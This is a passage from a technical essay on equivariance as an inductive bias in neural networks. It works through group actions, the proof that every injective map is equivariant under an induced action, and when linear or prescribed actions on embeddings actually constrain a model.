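# Equivariance as an Inductive Bias: Injective Maps, Group Actions on Embeddings, and Symmetry Regularisation versus Equivariant Architectures

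## Group actions, equivariance and inductive bias

A function is equivariant when transforming its input changes its output in a corresponding way. If a photograph is shifted ten pixels to the left, a program that outlines the people in it should shift the outlines by the same amount. Similarly, when a molecule rotates, the forces that a model predicts on its atoms should rotate with it. In machine learning, the function is usually a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from examples. Its output is often an embedding, the vector f(x) that the network computes from an input x for use in later steps.

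Researchers disagree about how much a designer gains by requiring equivariance. The textbook chapter *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* treats it as a constraint that shrinks the set of functions a network can learn, so that fewer examples suffice. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) likewise credits symmetry with better generalisation and better use of data. *Structuring Representations Using Group Invariants* (Shakerinava, Mondal and Ravanbakhsh, NeurIPS 2022) argues the opposite under the heading "Equivariance is Cheap, Actions Matter". It argues that any function that gives different inputs different outputs is already equivariant to any group, as long as the group's action on the outputs is not fixed in advance. The preprint of the same work, *Transformation Coding* (2022), calls equivariance in general "a very weak inductive bias". The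 two sides interpret the same equation differently, and a few definitions show where.

### Groups, actions and orbits

A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The bracketing of a longer combination must make no difference. One element, the identity, must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The turns of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. A turn by 90 followed by a turn by 180 is a turn by 270, and the turn by 270 undoes the turn by 90. Other groups are infinite, like the rotations by every possible angle. In many groups the order of combination matters. For example, turning a triangle and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first.

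So far the group is only a table of how turns combine. A group action specifies what each turn does to a picture. An action is a rule by which each element of the group moves the points of some space, such that the identity moves nothing and acting with h and then with g is the same as acting with their combination gh. For example, a two-by-two image has four brightness values, (a, b, c, d), listed clockwise from the top left corner. A clockwise quarter turn changes them to (d, a, b, c), and four quarter turns restore (a, b, c, d). The same group can also act on a compass arrow by rotating it, or on the caption "cat" by leaving it unchanged, which is called the trivial action.

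The orbit of a point is the set of points to which the group can move it. An image with one bright corner, (1, 0, 0, 0), has an orbit of four images. The checkerboard (1, 0, 1, 0) has an orbit of two, and an evenly grey image has an orbit of one. The orbits partition the space of images, so every image belongs to exactly one orbit.

A function f is invariant when f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g and every input x, and equivariant when f(gx) = g f(x). For the small image (a, b, c, d), with pixels listed clockwise from the top left, average brightness is invariant under quarter turns. The vector (u, v) is equivariant, where u = (b + c) − (a + d) is how much brighter the right half is than the left, and v = (a + b) − (c + d) is how much brighter the top is than the bottom. This vector points towards the brighter side of the image. Turning the image clockwise to (d, a, b, c) changes the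 vector to (v, −u), which is the original vector after a clockwise quarter turn. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the group acts trivially on the outputs.

An injective map never sends two different inputs to the same output. The arrow map is not injective, since an all-black and an all-white image both give (0, 0). Lossless image compression is injective, because different pictures always yield different files. An invariant function gives every input in an orbit the same output, so it can be injective only if the group leaves every input unchanged.

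An action is linear if every group element acts as a matrix. On the arrows, the clockwise quarter turn is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and on the four pixels it is a four-by-four matrix that permutes the coordinates. Many actions are nonlinear. For example, Shakerinava and colleagues rotate a three-dimensional model of a chair and give the network 48-by-48-pixel images of it. As the chair turns, some parts become hidden and others become visible, so no simple rule for moving pixels describes the change.

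"Representation" is ambiguous in this subject. Machine learning researchers use it for the vector that a network computes, while mathematicians use it for a linear action, and *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* extends the mathematical sense to any action. Using "embedding" for the vector and "linear action" for the matrices avoids the confusion.

### Two actions in one equation

The compact formula f(gx) = g f(x) hides something. The g on the left moves an input and the g on the right moves an embedding, and inputs and embeddings are different kinds of thing. With a dot for the action on inputs and a star for the action on embeddings, the equation is

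f(g · x) = g ∗ f(x).

The action on inputs (·) usually comes from the physical world, where cameras tilt and molecules rotate, and nobody needs a formula for it. Shakerinava and colleagues, for example, train on images of a swinging pendulum, where the transformation is a push on its pivot, without specifying how a push changes each pixel. The action on embeddings (⋆) is not part of the data. A designer can choose it, a researcher can estimate it from a trained network, or it can be left unspecified.

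An equivariant architecture is a network whose layers satisfy the equivariance equation for every setting of the weights. The problem itself usually fixes how the group acts on the input and the output. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* stresses that, for each intermediate space, the designer must choose how the space transforms as well as how many dimensions it has. The number of dimensions doesn't determine the action, since a pair of numbers may be an arrow (u, v) that turns with the image, or two quantities that a turn leaves unchanged, such as the average brightness and the brightness of the brightest pixel.

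The choice determines which operations a network may contain. Lippmann and Hamprecht use the example of the ReLU, a common operation that replaces every negative number with zero. Take the arrow (1, 1) and a half turn. Turning first gives (−1, −1), which the ReLU changes to (0, 0). Applying the ReLU first leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and the turn then gives (−1, −1). So the ReLU does not satisfy the equation when the star rotates arrows. On the four pixels, where a turn only permutes coordinates, the ReLU satisfies the equation because it treats every coordinate alike.

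No action on the embeddings can make ReLU equivariant to a half turn of two-dimensional vectors. ReLU sends both (−1, −1) and (−2, −2) to (0, 0). A half turn changes these inputs to (1, 1) and (2, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the action would have to send (0, 0) to both (1, 1) and (2, 2). In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) gives the general condition: an action on the embeddings exists exactly when inputs that share an embedding still share one after every transformation. An injective map always meets this condition because no two inputs share an embedding, and this is the central idea in the proof by Shakerinava and colleagues.

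Researchers can also look for a star, an operation on the features that matches a transformation of the image, in a network that was not designed to have one. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) fitted, for each transformation, the matrix and offset that best predict the features of the transformed image from those of the original. Some stars can be found without fitting. For example, a histogram of oriented gradients records the directions of edges in a grid of cells, so a mirror flip of the image only permutes the cells and the directions within them. Lenc and Vedaldi also noticed, eight years before the NeurIPS paper, that an invertible description always has some star, because one can recover the image, transform it and describe it again. They concluded that the structure of the star matters as well as its existence,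 and that it ought to be simple, for example linear, since simple predictors often use the features afterwards.

If the star action is left unspecified, the equation means only that some such action exists. That guarantee can be of little use, as lossless image files show. Decoding a file, rotating the picture by a quarter turn and encoding it again defines a valid action on files, and the file format is equivariant to quarter turns under that action. But the bytes of the rotated picture have no simple relation to the original bytes, so a program that reads the files gains nothing. The textbook definition takes both actions as given, while the NeurIPS argument concerns what the definition still implies when the star action can be chosen freely.

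People who use embeddings also need to know how the group acts on the embedding space. Under an equivariant f, one object corresponds to a whole orbit of embeddings, one for each transformed version of the object. Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024), in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations*, plotted such embeddings for rotated handwritten digits and found that the plot hid structure that became visible after they applied an invariant function. The plain distance between two embeddings depends on the digits' orientations. A sounder measure is the smallest distance over all transformations of one embedding, and computing it requires the action.

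### Inductive bias and the symmetry prior

A training set never determines a single function. Infinitely many functions match the labels on a thousand upright photographs but disagree about the next photograph. Inductive bias is what makes a learner favour some of these functions over others. It can be a restriction, which rules out certain functions whatever the data, or a preference, which penalises them but leaves them reachable. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) traces the restriction view to a formal model by Baxter, in which a smaller set of candidate functions improves the balance between two sources of error: excluding the true function and fitting chance features of the sample.

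A symmetry prior is an inductive bias in favour of functions that respect a chosen group. In small cases, we can count the weights it removes. A linear map from the four pixels to four numbers has 16 weights. Suppose it must commute with the quarter turns, which act on both sides as the shift from (a, b, c, d) to (d, a, b, c). The first row of weights then determines the others, so only 4 are free. Requiring it to commute with only the half turn leaves 8 free. *The Symmetry Budget* (Mohammad, Hasan et al., 2026) gives this count for signals of any length d arranged in a ring. An unconstrained map has d² free weights, and a map that respects a group of k shifts has d²/k. At length 12, the count ranges from 144 with no symmetry imposed to 12 with all 12 shifts.

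Equivariance is expected to improve generalisation because a correct answer on one input x extends to its whole orbit, the set of inputs gx for g in the group G. Suppose the correct answers transform by a known action, and the network f is equivariant with the same action. If f(x) is correct, then f(gx) = g f(x) is the correct answer on gx for every g. Under quarter turns, one labelled picture can therefore replace four. This is the reasoning behind the claim that equivariance reduces the data needed by a factor of |G|, the number of elements in G. In this argument the factor is an upper limit, since a picture that looks the same after a half turn has a smaller orbit and so replaces fewer examples.

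If an equivariant network gives two styles of the letter A the same embedding, f(x) = f(x′), then it also gives them the same embedding after a rotation g turns both on their side, because f(gx) = g f(x) = g f(x′) = f(gx′). An unconstrained network might give the rotated letters different embeddings.

When a network has an embedding in the middle, its later layers must also respect the star, the group's action on that embedding, and this is easier when the star is simple. If the star rotates the arrow (u, v), the arrow's length is invariant, so any classifier that uses only the length treats all four orientations alike. If the star is "decode, turn, encode", finding an invariant function of the file is the same problem as finding one of the original input.

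A designer can only build in symmetries that are known beforehand. *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* notes that someone who knew every transformation that preserves the labels would need only one labelled example per class, but would already know the labelling. The symmetries that designers do name may also be wrong, or only roughly right. For example, rotation can change a digit's label, since a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. Mohammad and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in their ring model by adding a non-symmetric part of adjustable size to a symmetric target. With signals of length 12, fixed noise and a non-symmetric part one tenth the size of the symmetric one, the fully symmetric layer had the smaller error up to roughly 3,300 training examples, and the unconstrained layer had the smaller error beyond that. When the non-symmetric part was four times larger, the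 changeover came at a little over 200. These thresholds are specific to linear maps on synthetic signals, but the direction of the effect should be the same elsewhere.

Three ways of supplying a symmetry prior are common, and all three appear in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), a study of fluid flow. An equivariant architecture restricts the layers so that the network satisfies the equivariance equation whatever its weights. Symmetry regularisation leaves the layers unrestricted and adds a penalty for departures from symmetry to the loss, which training minimises. Data augmentation trains an ordinary network on transformed copies of the examples, with the targets transformed to match.

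An equivariant architecture restricts the model to equivariant functions, while a penalty or augmentation only encourages the model to learn one. With a penalty, the designer can set how strong this encouragement is. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) describes a bias towards invariance that can be traded off gradually against structure in the data that does depend on the angle. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent move towards augmentation and loss terms in scientific fields with plentiful data. The drawbacks of exact equivariance it lists include harder implementation, trouble with scaling, and a set of functions that is too narrow when the symmetry is only approximate. An architecture also fixes the group action on the embeddings at every layer, whereas a penalty can impose an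 action on a chosen embedding. Augmentation fixes only the actions on the inputs and final targets, not on the embeddings in between.

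## The proof that every injective map is equivariant

Proposition 4.1 of Shakerinava and colleagues, which is the same in the February 2022 preprint and the NeurIPS version, gives a test for equivariance when nobody has fixed the star in advance. The test involves only the function f and the action on inputs. The function f is equivariant, for some action on its embeddings, if for every transformation g and every pair of inputs x and x′

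f(x) = f(x′) exactly when f(gx) = f(gx′).

Inputs that share an embedding must still share one after any transformation, and inputs with different embeddings must still have different ones.

An injective function passes this test for any group. Two different inputs x and x′ remain different after a transformation g, since g⁻¹ could not otherwise restore both of them. An injective f therefore gives them different embeddings both before and after the transformation, so any injective function is equivariant to any group acting on its inputs (Corollary 4.2).

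It is enough to check that inputs sharing an embedding still share one after any transformation in the group. The converse follows, because if f(gx) = f(gx′), applying g⁻¹ to both inputs gives f(x) = f(x′). Sun also studies changes that have no inverse, such as blurring, and states only the first condition, not its converse.

### Building the action

The proof constructs the missing action. Take an injective f and an embedding z that f produces from some input. Only one input has this embedding, so z identifies it, and f⁻¹(z) denotes that input. Now let g act on z by decoding, transforming and encoding again:

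g ∗ z = f(g f⁻¹(z)).

This rule is called the induced action. If z = f(x), decoding z gives x, so g ∗ f(x) = f(gx), which is the equivariance equation.

The preprint's appendix stops there, without checking that the rule obeys the two laws of a group action. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, carried out both checks. For the identity e, we have e ∗ z = f(f⁻¹(z)) = z. For h followed by g,

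g ∗ (h ∗ z) = f(g f⁻¹(f(h f⁻¹(z)))) = f(gh f⁻¹(z)) = (gh) ∗ z,

because the f⁻¹ in the middle undoes the f beside it.

Bökman and Kahl also proved that this action is unique. Any action that satisfies the equation has to send f(x) to f(gx), and every embedding that f produces has the form f(x). Each injective f therefore determines exactly one action on its embeddings, and getting a simpler action means changing f.

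When f is not injective, f⁻¹(z) is the set of inputs with embedding z. We define g ∗ z as f(gx) for any x in this set. The choice of x doesn't matter because, by the condition in the proposition, f(x) = f(x′) = z implies f(gx) = f(gx′). The group laws follow as before. Since h ∗ z = f(hx), hx is one of the inputs with embedding h ∗ z, so g ∗ (h ∗ z) = f(ghx) = (gh) ∗ z. The appendix contains a slip at this step. It requires gx = gx′, which is impossible when x and x′ differ, but the argument needs only f(gx) = f(gx′).

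Shakerinava and colleagues state and prove only that the condition implies that an action exists. Conversely, if an action exists and f(x) = f(x′), then f(gx) = g ∗ f(x) = g ∗ f(x′) = f(gx′), so the condition holds. An action on the embeddings therefore exists if and only if the condition holds.

### A map that fails the test

Some functions are not equivariant. Sun gives the example of a function that takes two numbers, (u, v), and keeps only u, with a transformation that swaps the two. The inputs (1, 2) and (1, 3) both have the embedding 1. After the swap they are (2, 1) and (3, 1), with embeddings 2 and 3, and no rule applied to the number 1 can yield both. The embedding may still be perfect for a task that depends only on u.

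Bökman and Kahl use the same map as the first layer of a small network whose second layer multiplies everything by zero. The network always outputs 0, so it is invariant to the swap and therefore equivariant from end to end, yet its first layer is not equivariant under any action. They repair the example by treating all first-layer outputs that lead to the same final output as one point, after which an action exists. They add that this repair has little practical use, since the merged space may no longer be a vector space on which ordinary layers can operate.

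Trained networks also discard information, and Sun tested how far the condition holds in four pretrained image networks. Two images counted as equal if the model's frozen readout placed them closer together than 99% of all pairs. After a hue rotation, 25% to 46% of the equal pairs were still equal, compared with 1% expected by chance. After blurring, 58% to 82% were still equal. The condition therefore holds only partly at the readout, where many images do end up close together.

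### Four points and a quarter turn

A small example shows how much freedom the corollary leaves. Four points lie on a circle at north, east, south and west, and a clockwise quarter turn sends each point to the next one around the circle. One encoder gives each point a number, and another gives each a corner of a square.

| Point | Code on a line | Code in the plane |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | (1, 1) |
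| East | 5 | (1, −1) |
| South | 1 | (−1, −1) |
| West | 7 | (−1, 1) |

The four numbers are all different, so the first encoder is injective and the corollary applies. The induced action of a quarter turn sends 0 to 5, 5 to 1, 1 to 7 and 7 to 0. A half turn swaps 0 with 1 and 5 with 7. Four quarter turns restore every code.

This action is only a lookup table, and no affine map of the line, z → az + b, reproduces it. Sending 0 to 5 requires b = 5, and sending 5 to 1 then requires a = −4/5, but that map sends 1 to 4.2 instead of 7. No other four distinct codes on the line would work either. Applying the map four times must return each code to itself, which requires a⁴ = 1, so a is 1 or −1. If a = 1, the map is a shift, which never returns a code to its starting point unless it moves nothing. If a = −1, the map is a reflection, which returns each code to its starting point after two steps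 and so never visits four codes in turn.

By contrast, a single matrix describes the quarter turn on the corners of the square. The matrix that turned the brightness arrows, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), carries each corner to the next one, and it also applies to every other point in the plane.

The proposition applies equally to both encoders, and the same is true of any equivariant encoder and a scrambled copy of it. Let f be equivariant with some action ⋆ on the embedding space, and let s be any invertible map from that space to itself. Then s(f(x)) is also equivariant, with the action that undoes s, applies ⋆ and then reapplies s. Equivariance to an unspecified action therefore doesn't distinguish a tidy embedding from a scrambled one.

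The codes 0, 5, 1 and 7 are equivariant to all 24 permutations of the four points, most of which have nothing to do with rotation. The only functions that meet the condition for every permutation of their inputs are the injective ones and the constant ones. If two inputs shared an embedding and a third had a different one, swapping the second with the third would break the condition. An injective function meets the condition for every group, so meeting it for one group is no evidence that the function reflects that group's structure.

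The test does restrict which inputs a function may merge, meaning send to the same embedding. There are 15 ways to sort four points into sets that share an embedding, counting the case where each point keeps its own. Six of them merge one pair, three merge two pairs, four merge a triple, one merges everything and one merges nothing. Only 3 of the 15 pass the test for quarter turns:

- All four points have different embeddings.
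- North shares an embedding with south, and east shares another with west.
- All four points share one embedding.

A map that merges only north and east, for example, cannot be equivariant, because a quarter turn moves them to east and south, which have different embeddings. For twelve points on a ring and all twelve rotations, 6 of the 4,213,597 possible merging patterns allow equivariance.

But any function that gives the four points four different numbers passes the test, whatever the order or spacing of those numbers. Although the 12 forbidden patterns are most of the possible patterns, four numbers drawn at random from a continuous range are all different with probability one, so a random encoder of the four points is equivariant with probability one.

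### Choosing the action before the function

Now suppose the star is chosen before the function, and a clockwise quarter turn of the points must rotate the embeddings by the matrix above. A function from the four points to the plane is determined by eight numbers, two coordinates for each point. If north has the embedding (p, q), the equation forces (q, −p) for east, (−p, −q) for south and (−q, p) for west. One more turn returns to (p, q), so the requirements are consistent, and only p and q remain free. Eight numbers chosen at random therefore violate the equation with probability one.

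With a hundred separate rings of four points, the count falls from 800 to 200. This factor of four is the number of elements in the group, and it matches the factor by which people expect equivariance to reduce the data needed. A designer who knows the embedding of north can also calculate the other three. The induced action doesn't allow this, because its formula contains f. To find where the quarter turn sends the code 0, we must already know that east has the code 5.

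The star the designer prescribes also matters. If a quarter turn of the points must flip the sign of both coordinates, the embedding of east is the negative of north's and the embedding of south equals north's, so opposite points merge. If the quarter turn must leave embeddings unchanged, all four points merge. All three prescriptions leave two numbers free, and they produce the three permitted patterns in turn.

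A map can be equivariant under a prescribed action and still send different inputs to the same point. With the rotation matrix, for example, p = q = 0 is a solution that sends every point to the origin. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) makes this point about encoders whose embeddings a second model learns to predict, noting that equivariance alone admits degenerate solutions, including collapse. It therefore adds a stronger requirement, that the agent's move be recoverable from the embeddings before and after it. In the method of Shakerinava and colleagues, injectivity prevents the collapse and a loss term pushes the star towards a simple form. Without the loss term, injectivity would still permit the codes 0, 5, 1 and 7.

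"f is equivariant" can therefore mean either that some action on the embeddings satisfies the equation or that this particular action does. The corollary concerns the first meaning, while the reduction from eight numbers to two relies on the second.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof treats inputs and embeddings as sets, with no notion of distance or nearness. In the example, the induced action is defined only on the codes 0, 1, 5 and 7. If rounding error turned 5 into 5.01, the action would be undefined there. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) writes the action with the same decode-and-encode formula and notes that, where f does not reach the whole embedding space, the formula does not define the action on the rest. The corollary is worded as if the action covered the whole space. As a statement about sets, it is easy to repair by leaving every point that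 f never produces where it is, and all the group laws then hold. But 5 then moves to 1 while 5.01 stays put, and no downstream layer could make use of such a rule.

Continuity can rule out encoders that the set-level argument permits. *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators* (2021) proves that no continuous encoder with a continuous inverse can split an image's embedding into an invariant part, which identifies the object, and an equivariant part, which records which of finitely many transformed versions is present. The equivariant part would take only finitely many values, and a continuous function on the space of all images cannot jump between them. Similarly, splitting a number into its size and its sign is injective, so the corollary applies under a change of sign, but the sign jumps at zero and a continuous network cannot reproduce it exactly.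 The corollary still holds for continuous injective encoders, but the induced action may be unable to take the form a designer wants.

According to the paper, f has to be injective only on the data manifold, the set of inputs that the data come from. The paper suggests ensuring this with a decoder or with a loss term that pushes embeddings apart. The set must also contain the transformed versions of its members. Suppose that a network sees only north and east in training and gives them the codes 0 and 5, so it is injective on its training data. If it then gives south the code 0 and west the code 7, no action on the codes can satisfy the equation, because a quarter turn takes north to east and south to west and would have to send 0 to both 5 and 7. Injectivity on a training set therefore guarantees nothing about the rest of the orbit, and even a function that is injective everywhere may give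 unseen inputs any unused codes.

The premise of injectivity can be very easy to meet on real data. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard transformer language model gives different prompts different embeddings with probability one. They treat the squared distance between two prompts' embeddings as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. For any two prompts, they find weights that give them different embeddings, which rules out the first case. They then show that gradient descent, after any finite number of steps, does not move randomly initialised weights into the measure-zero set. The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, and rounding in the network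 could still give two prompts the same embedding, but the researchers found no such collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.

Together with the corollary, this result implies that nearly every such language model is equivariant to reversing the order of the tokens (word fragments) in a prompt, and to any other permutation of the set of prompts. Reversal undoes itself, so it generates a group of two elements. One can compute the action with an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, which recovers a prompt from the model's internal states at one layer by trying candidate tokens at each position until the state matches. Reversing the recovered prompt and running the model again gives the star applied to the original states. This equivariance is not evidence that the model has learned anything about reversal, since the reversing happens outside the model, on the recovered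 text.

### The reply that designers always fix the action

An obvious objection is that designers of equivariant networks never face the situation the corollary describes. Bökman and Kahl, like most writers on the subject, define equivariance relative to two given linear actions, one on inputs and one on outputs. For example, the designer of a convolutional network decides before training that a shift of the image must shift each feature map. Under that definition, an injective function need not be equivariant, so the proposition does not affect the usual claims that equivariance reduces the amount of training data needed.

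The reply is correct about architectures, but it doesn't cover claims about the inside of a trained network, where no designer has specified an action. When Bökman and Kahl ask whether each layer of an equivariant network is equivariant, they allow any linear action on the middle layers. The question is useful because the actions must be linear, and the ReLU then narrows them to permutations of coordinates with positive rescaling. Saying that a hidden layer "is equivariant" without specifying the kind of action would mean very little.

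Shakerinava and colleagues accept that existing equivariant networks work well, and they credit the group action for this. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, they add to the preprint that the networks' strong performance "should be attributed" to the simple, linear action of the group on the embedding space. On this view, the architectures succeed because of a choice that their designers made but gave little credit.

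The proposition supports part of this. It shows that equivariance with an unconstrained action cannot explain the networks' success, since nearly every function has it, but it does not show that linearity is what matters. If we replace the rotation matrix in the four-point example with a scrambled, thoroughly nonlinear version of the same rotation, and fix that in advance, the embedding of north still determines the other three, and two free numbers still remain. By this count the saving comes from fixing the action in advance, whether or not it is linear. Linearity makes embeddings easier to use, because the layers that read them are built largely from matrices. When the matrices are not fixed in advance, how much a linear action excludes depends on the number of dimensions. For example, a quarter turn can act affinely on the corners of a square but not on any four codes on a line.

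*Equivariance by Contrast* (2025) assumes that observations come from hidden variables through an unknown injective function, and that the group acts on those variables by matrices. It fixes only this kind of action and estimates the matrices from data. Under these assumptions, the method provably recovers both the hidden variables and the matrices up to a linear transformation. If any action were allowed, every invertible function of the hidden variables would fit equally well.

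## Which actions on the embedding constrain a model

Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the success of equivariant networks to the group's simple, linear action on the embeddings. But linearity alone can constrain a model as little as equivariance does. For example, if the four compass points are encoded as 0, 5, 1 and 7, no affine map of the line reproduces a quarter turn, but a longer embedding built from the same codes makes the turn linear.

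### A linear action for any code

Let h be the encoder that produces the four codes, and let r be the clockwise quarter turn. The new embedding lists the code of a point, followed by its codes after one, two and three quarter turns:

F(x) = (h(x), h(rx), h(r²x), h(r³x)).

| Point | Code h(x) | List F(x) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | (0, 5, 1, 7) |
| East | 5 | (5, 1, 7, 0) |
| South | 1 | (1, 7, 0, 5) |
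| West | 7 | (7, 0, 5, 1) |

Turning a point moves the first entry of its list to the end. One permutation matrix does this for all four lists, and it preserves the distance between any two vectors.

The construction works for any finite group and any h. The embedding has one coordinate for each group element k, which stores h(kx). After a transformation g, coordinate k holds h(kgx), which was previously in coordinate kg. So g only permutes the coordinates, and this action is called the regular representation. The function h can even be an untrained network, and if h is injective, so is F. However, computing F requires computing kx for every k and running h on each result. This is impossible for Shakerinava and colleagues' images of a turning chair, because one image doesn't show the far side.

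*Neural Fourier Transform* (Koyama, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2023) proves a result for compact groups, which include all finite groups and the rotations but not the shifts along an unbounded line. A non-trivial equivariant map into a space with a linear action exists if and only if there is a non-trivial kernel that doesn't change when the group transforms both inputs. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures similarity as an inner product in some vector space. Averaging an ordinary kernel over the group produces one that doesn't change, so such maps exist under mild conditions, though the vector space may have infinitely many dimensions.

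A group can often act linearly on an embedding with finitely many dimensions. The Mostow–Palais theorem, from two papers of 1957, applies to a compact group acting smoothly on a compact manifold (a smooth space such as a circle or a sphere). *Minimal dimension equivariant embeddings of real and complex flag manifolds* (Wang and Yin, 2026) states its conclusion that some smooth embedding into ordinary N-dimensional space lets every group element act as a distance-preserving matrix. *Equivariant embedding theorems and topological index maps* (2009) gives an if-and-only-if version for more general spaces. One of its conditions is that the points have only finitely many kinds of stabiliser, where a point's stabiliser is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged. This condition fails, for example, for infinitely many circles where one full turn of the group turns the nth circle n times.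 Every finite cyclic group is then a stabiliser, but a finite-dimensional linear action of the group can have only finitely many of them as stabilisers.

The theorem guarantees only that some N exists, and the smallest N can be larger than a designer would guess. Take a plain rod with two identical ends, free to point in any direction. Two angles describe its direction, but a three-dimensional vector that rotates with the rod cannot encode it. Turning the rod about its own length changes nothing, so the vector would have to lie along the rod. Swapping the ends also changes nothing but would reverse the vector, so the vector must be zero. Five numbers are enough. If u is a unit vector along the rod, the products of its coordinates form a symmetric three-by-three matrix that is the same for u and −u. Its diagonal sums to 1, so five of its entries determine the rest.

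Requiring the action on the embeddings to be linear also rules out few actions on the inputs. *Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (2023) proves that encoding an input, multiplying its embedding by a matrix and decoding the result can approximate nonlinear actions of compact groups, for example when only the identity leaves any input unchanged and the space of orbits has no holes of a certain kind.

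### Dimension, distance and the number of objects

The listed code was built to suit the action. With enough dimensions, one can also start from arbitrary embeddings and find a linear action afterwards. Take any four linearly independent vectors in four dimensions (none is a weighted sum of the others), assign them to north, east, south and west, and make them the columns of a matrix Z. Let P be the permutation matrix that replaces each column of Z with the next, so that ZP has the columns east, south, west, north. Then

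M = Z P Z⁻¹

sends each embedding to the next one. Four applications give Z P⁴ Z⁻¹, which is the identity, so M defines a linear action of the quarter turns. Four vectors drawn at random from a continuous distribution are linearly independent with probability one. A random encoder of the four points into four dimensions therefore has a linear induced action.

With fewer dimensions, the requirement excludes some codes. In three dimensions, an affine map can still carry any four points around the cycle if they do not lie in one plane. In the plane, four distinct codes that do not all lie on one line must be the corners of a parallelogram, in order. On a line, no four distinct codes satisfy the requirement.

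Preserving distances is a stronger requirement, and it still applies in higher dimensions. The four distances between consecutive codes must be equal, and so must the two diagonals. In the plane, only a square meets both conditions. In four dimensions, the matrix M above usually stretches some directions and shrinks others, because random codes generally don't meet these conditions.

The number of objects also matters, because the same matrix must work for all of them. The table shows how many numbers remain free under each requirement for a hundred separate rings of four points embedded in four dimensions.

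| Requirement on the embeddings | One ring | A hundred rings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1,600 |
| Some linear action exists | 16 | 412 |
| Some distance-preserving linear action exists | 9 | 405 |
| One prescribed linear action holds | 4 | 400 |

In the bottom row, each ring contributes the four coordinates of its north point, and the matrix determines its other points. If the matrix is free, choosing it adds at most 12 parameters, because Z has 16 entries but a four-dimensional family of changes to Z leaves M the same. If the matrix must preserve distances, choosing it adds at most 5. A learned action differs from a prescribed one only in these few parameters, which all the rings share.

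Requiring the action to be linear without specifying its matrix therefore removes none of the freedom for one ring and almost three quarters of it for a hundred. A linear map on d dimensions can fit any d before-and-after pairs whose starting vectors are linearly independent. Only additional pairs test whether the action is linear, so a 512-dimensional embedding of 128 images, each in four orientations, can pass even if the model has learned nothing about rotation. The test is hard to pass with a million images, but if each image may have its own matrix, it is easy to pass whatever the size of the dataset.

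Koyama and colleagues faced this last problem because one version of their method fits a separate matrix to each short sequence of observations. Two features keep the fit from being trivial. In their main test, each embedding was a table with 10 rows and 16 columns, and a single 10-by-10 matrix had to transform all 16 columns. They also fitted the matrix on the first two observations and trained the network to predict the third.

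### Which linear action

A linear action of a compact group splits into blocks that don't mix, and a block that splits no further is called irreducible. For quarter turns acting on a list (a, b, c, d), the blocks are:

- the sum a + b + c + d, which a turn leaves unchanged;
- the alternating sum a − b + c − d, which changes sign;
- the pair (a − c, b − d), which rotates like an arrow.

North's list (0, 5, 1, 7) has sum 13, alternating sum −11 and arrow (−1, −2). The square code in the plane contains only the arrow. Both codes are injective, and both actions are linear and preserve distances, but the actions differ.

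This example contradicts the claim by Koyama and colleagues that any two invertible equivariant maps into linear spaces correspond to the same set of irreducible blocks. The square and the list are both invertible, and the embeddings span the space in each case, but one has a single block and the other has three. Their argument does show that each invariant kernel determines its own action. But different kernels can give different actions, so linearity and injectivity together do not determine the blocks.

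When the embedding is too small to hold every block, training can determine which blocks it keeps. Koyama and colleagues tested this on artificial signals of 128 time steps, each a sum of seven waves, two of them ten times fainter than the others. They warped the time axis so that a shift was no longer a linear operation on the samples. The embedding had room for five frequencies, and the network, which was never told the frequencies, kept the five strong ones. Over 100 repetitions with random sets of frequencies, the false negative rate was 0.035 and the false positive rate was 0.022. A theorem in the same paper shows that, under its assumptions, the best autoencoder of limited size keeps the blocks that carry the strongest signal.

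In a compression test on similar signals, prescribing the matrices gave a much lower reconstruction error (about 0.00004) than fixing only their block form and having the network estimate the entries (about 0.02). The comparison favours the prescribed version because it was also given the size of every shift. An ordinary Fourier transform, which ignores the warping, had an error of 8.1. Koyama and colleagues have no proof that training finds the right solution, and their method needs pairs or sequences of related observations.

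A known action also lets a designer treat the blocks separately. In *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees*, Ordoñez-Apraez, Kostić and colleagues (2026) assume a known finite group that acts by known matrices on inputs and targets, and data whose distribution the group leaves unchanged. The operator that turns functions of the target into predictions from the input then splits into independent parts, one for each type of block. They build this split into the model and derive error bounds for finite samples. Bounds of this form require a specified action.

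The choice of blocks also limits the nonlinear layers. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and *Piecewise Linear Equivariant Maps for Compact Groups* (2026) studies when a nonzero equivariant function of this kind exists between two irreducible actions. It finds that continuous groups restrict these maps in a way that finite groups do not. Suppose one pair of features turns by θ when the image turns by θ, and another pair turns by 2θ. Wherever a map from the first pair to the second is linear, with matrix L, equivariance under small turns requires LJ = 2JL, where J is the quarter turn matrix. Only L = 0 satisfies this, so no nonzero piecewise linear equivariant map exists. If the group contains only the five turns by multiples of 72 degrees, it has no arbitrarily small turns, and a nonzero map exists. This map sends five evenly spaced rays to five rays at double the angle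 and interpolates linearly between them.

### What a poor choice loses

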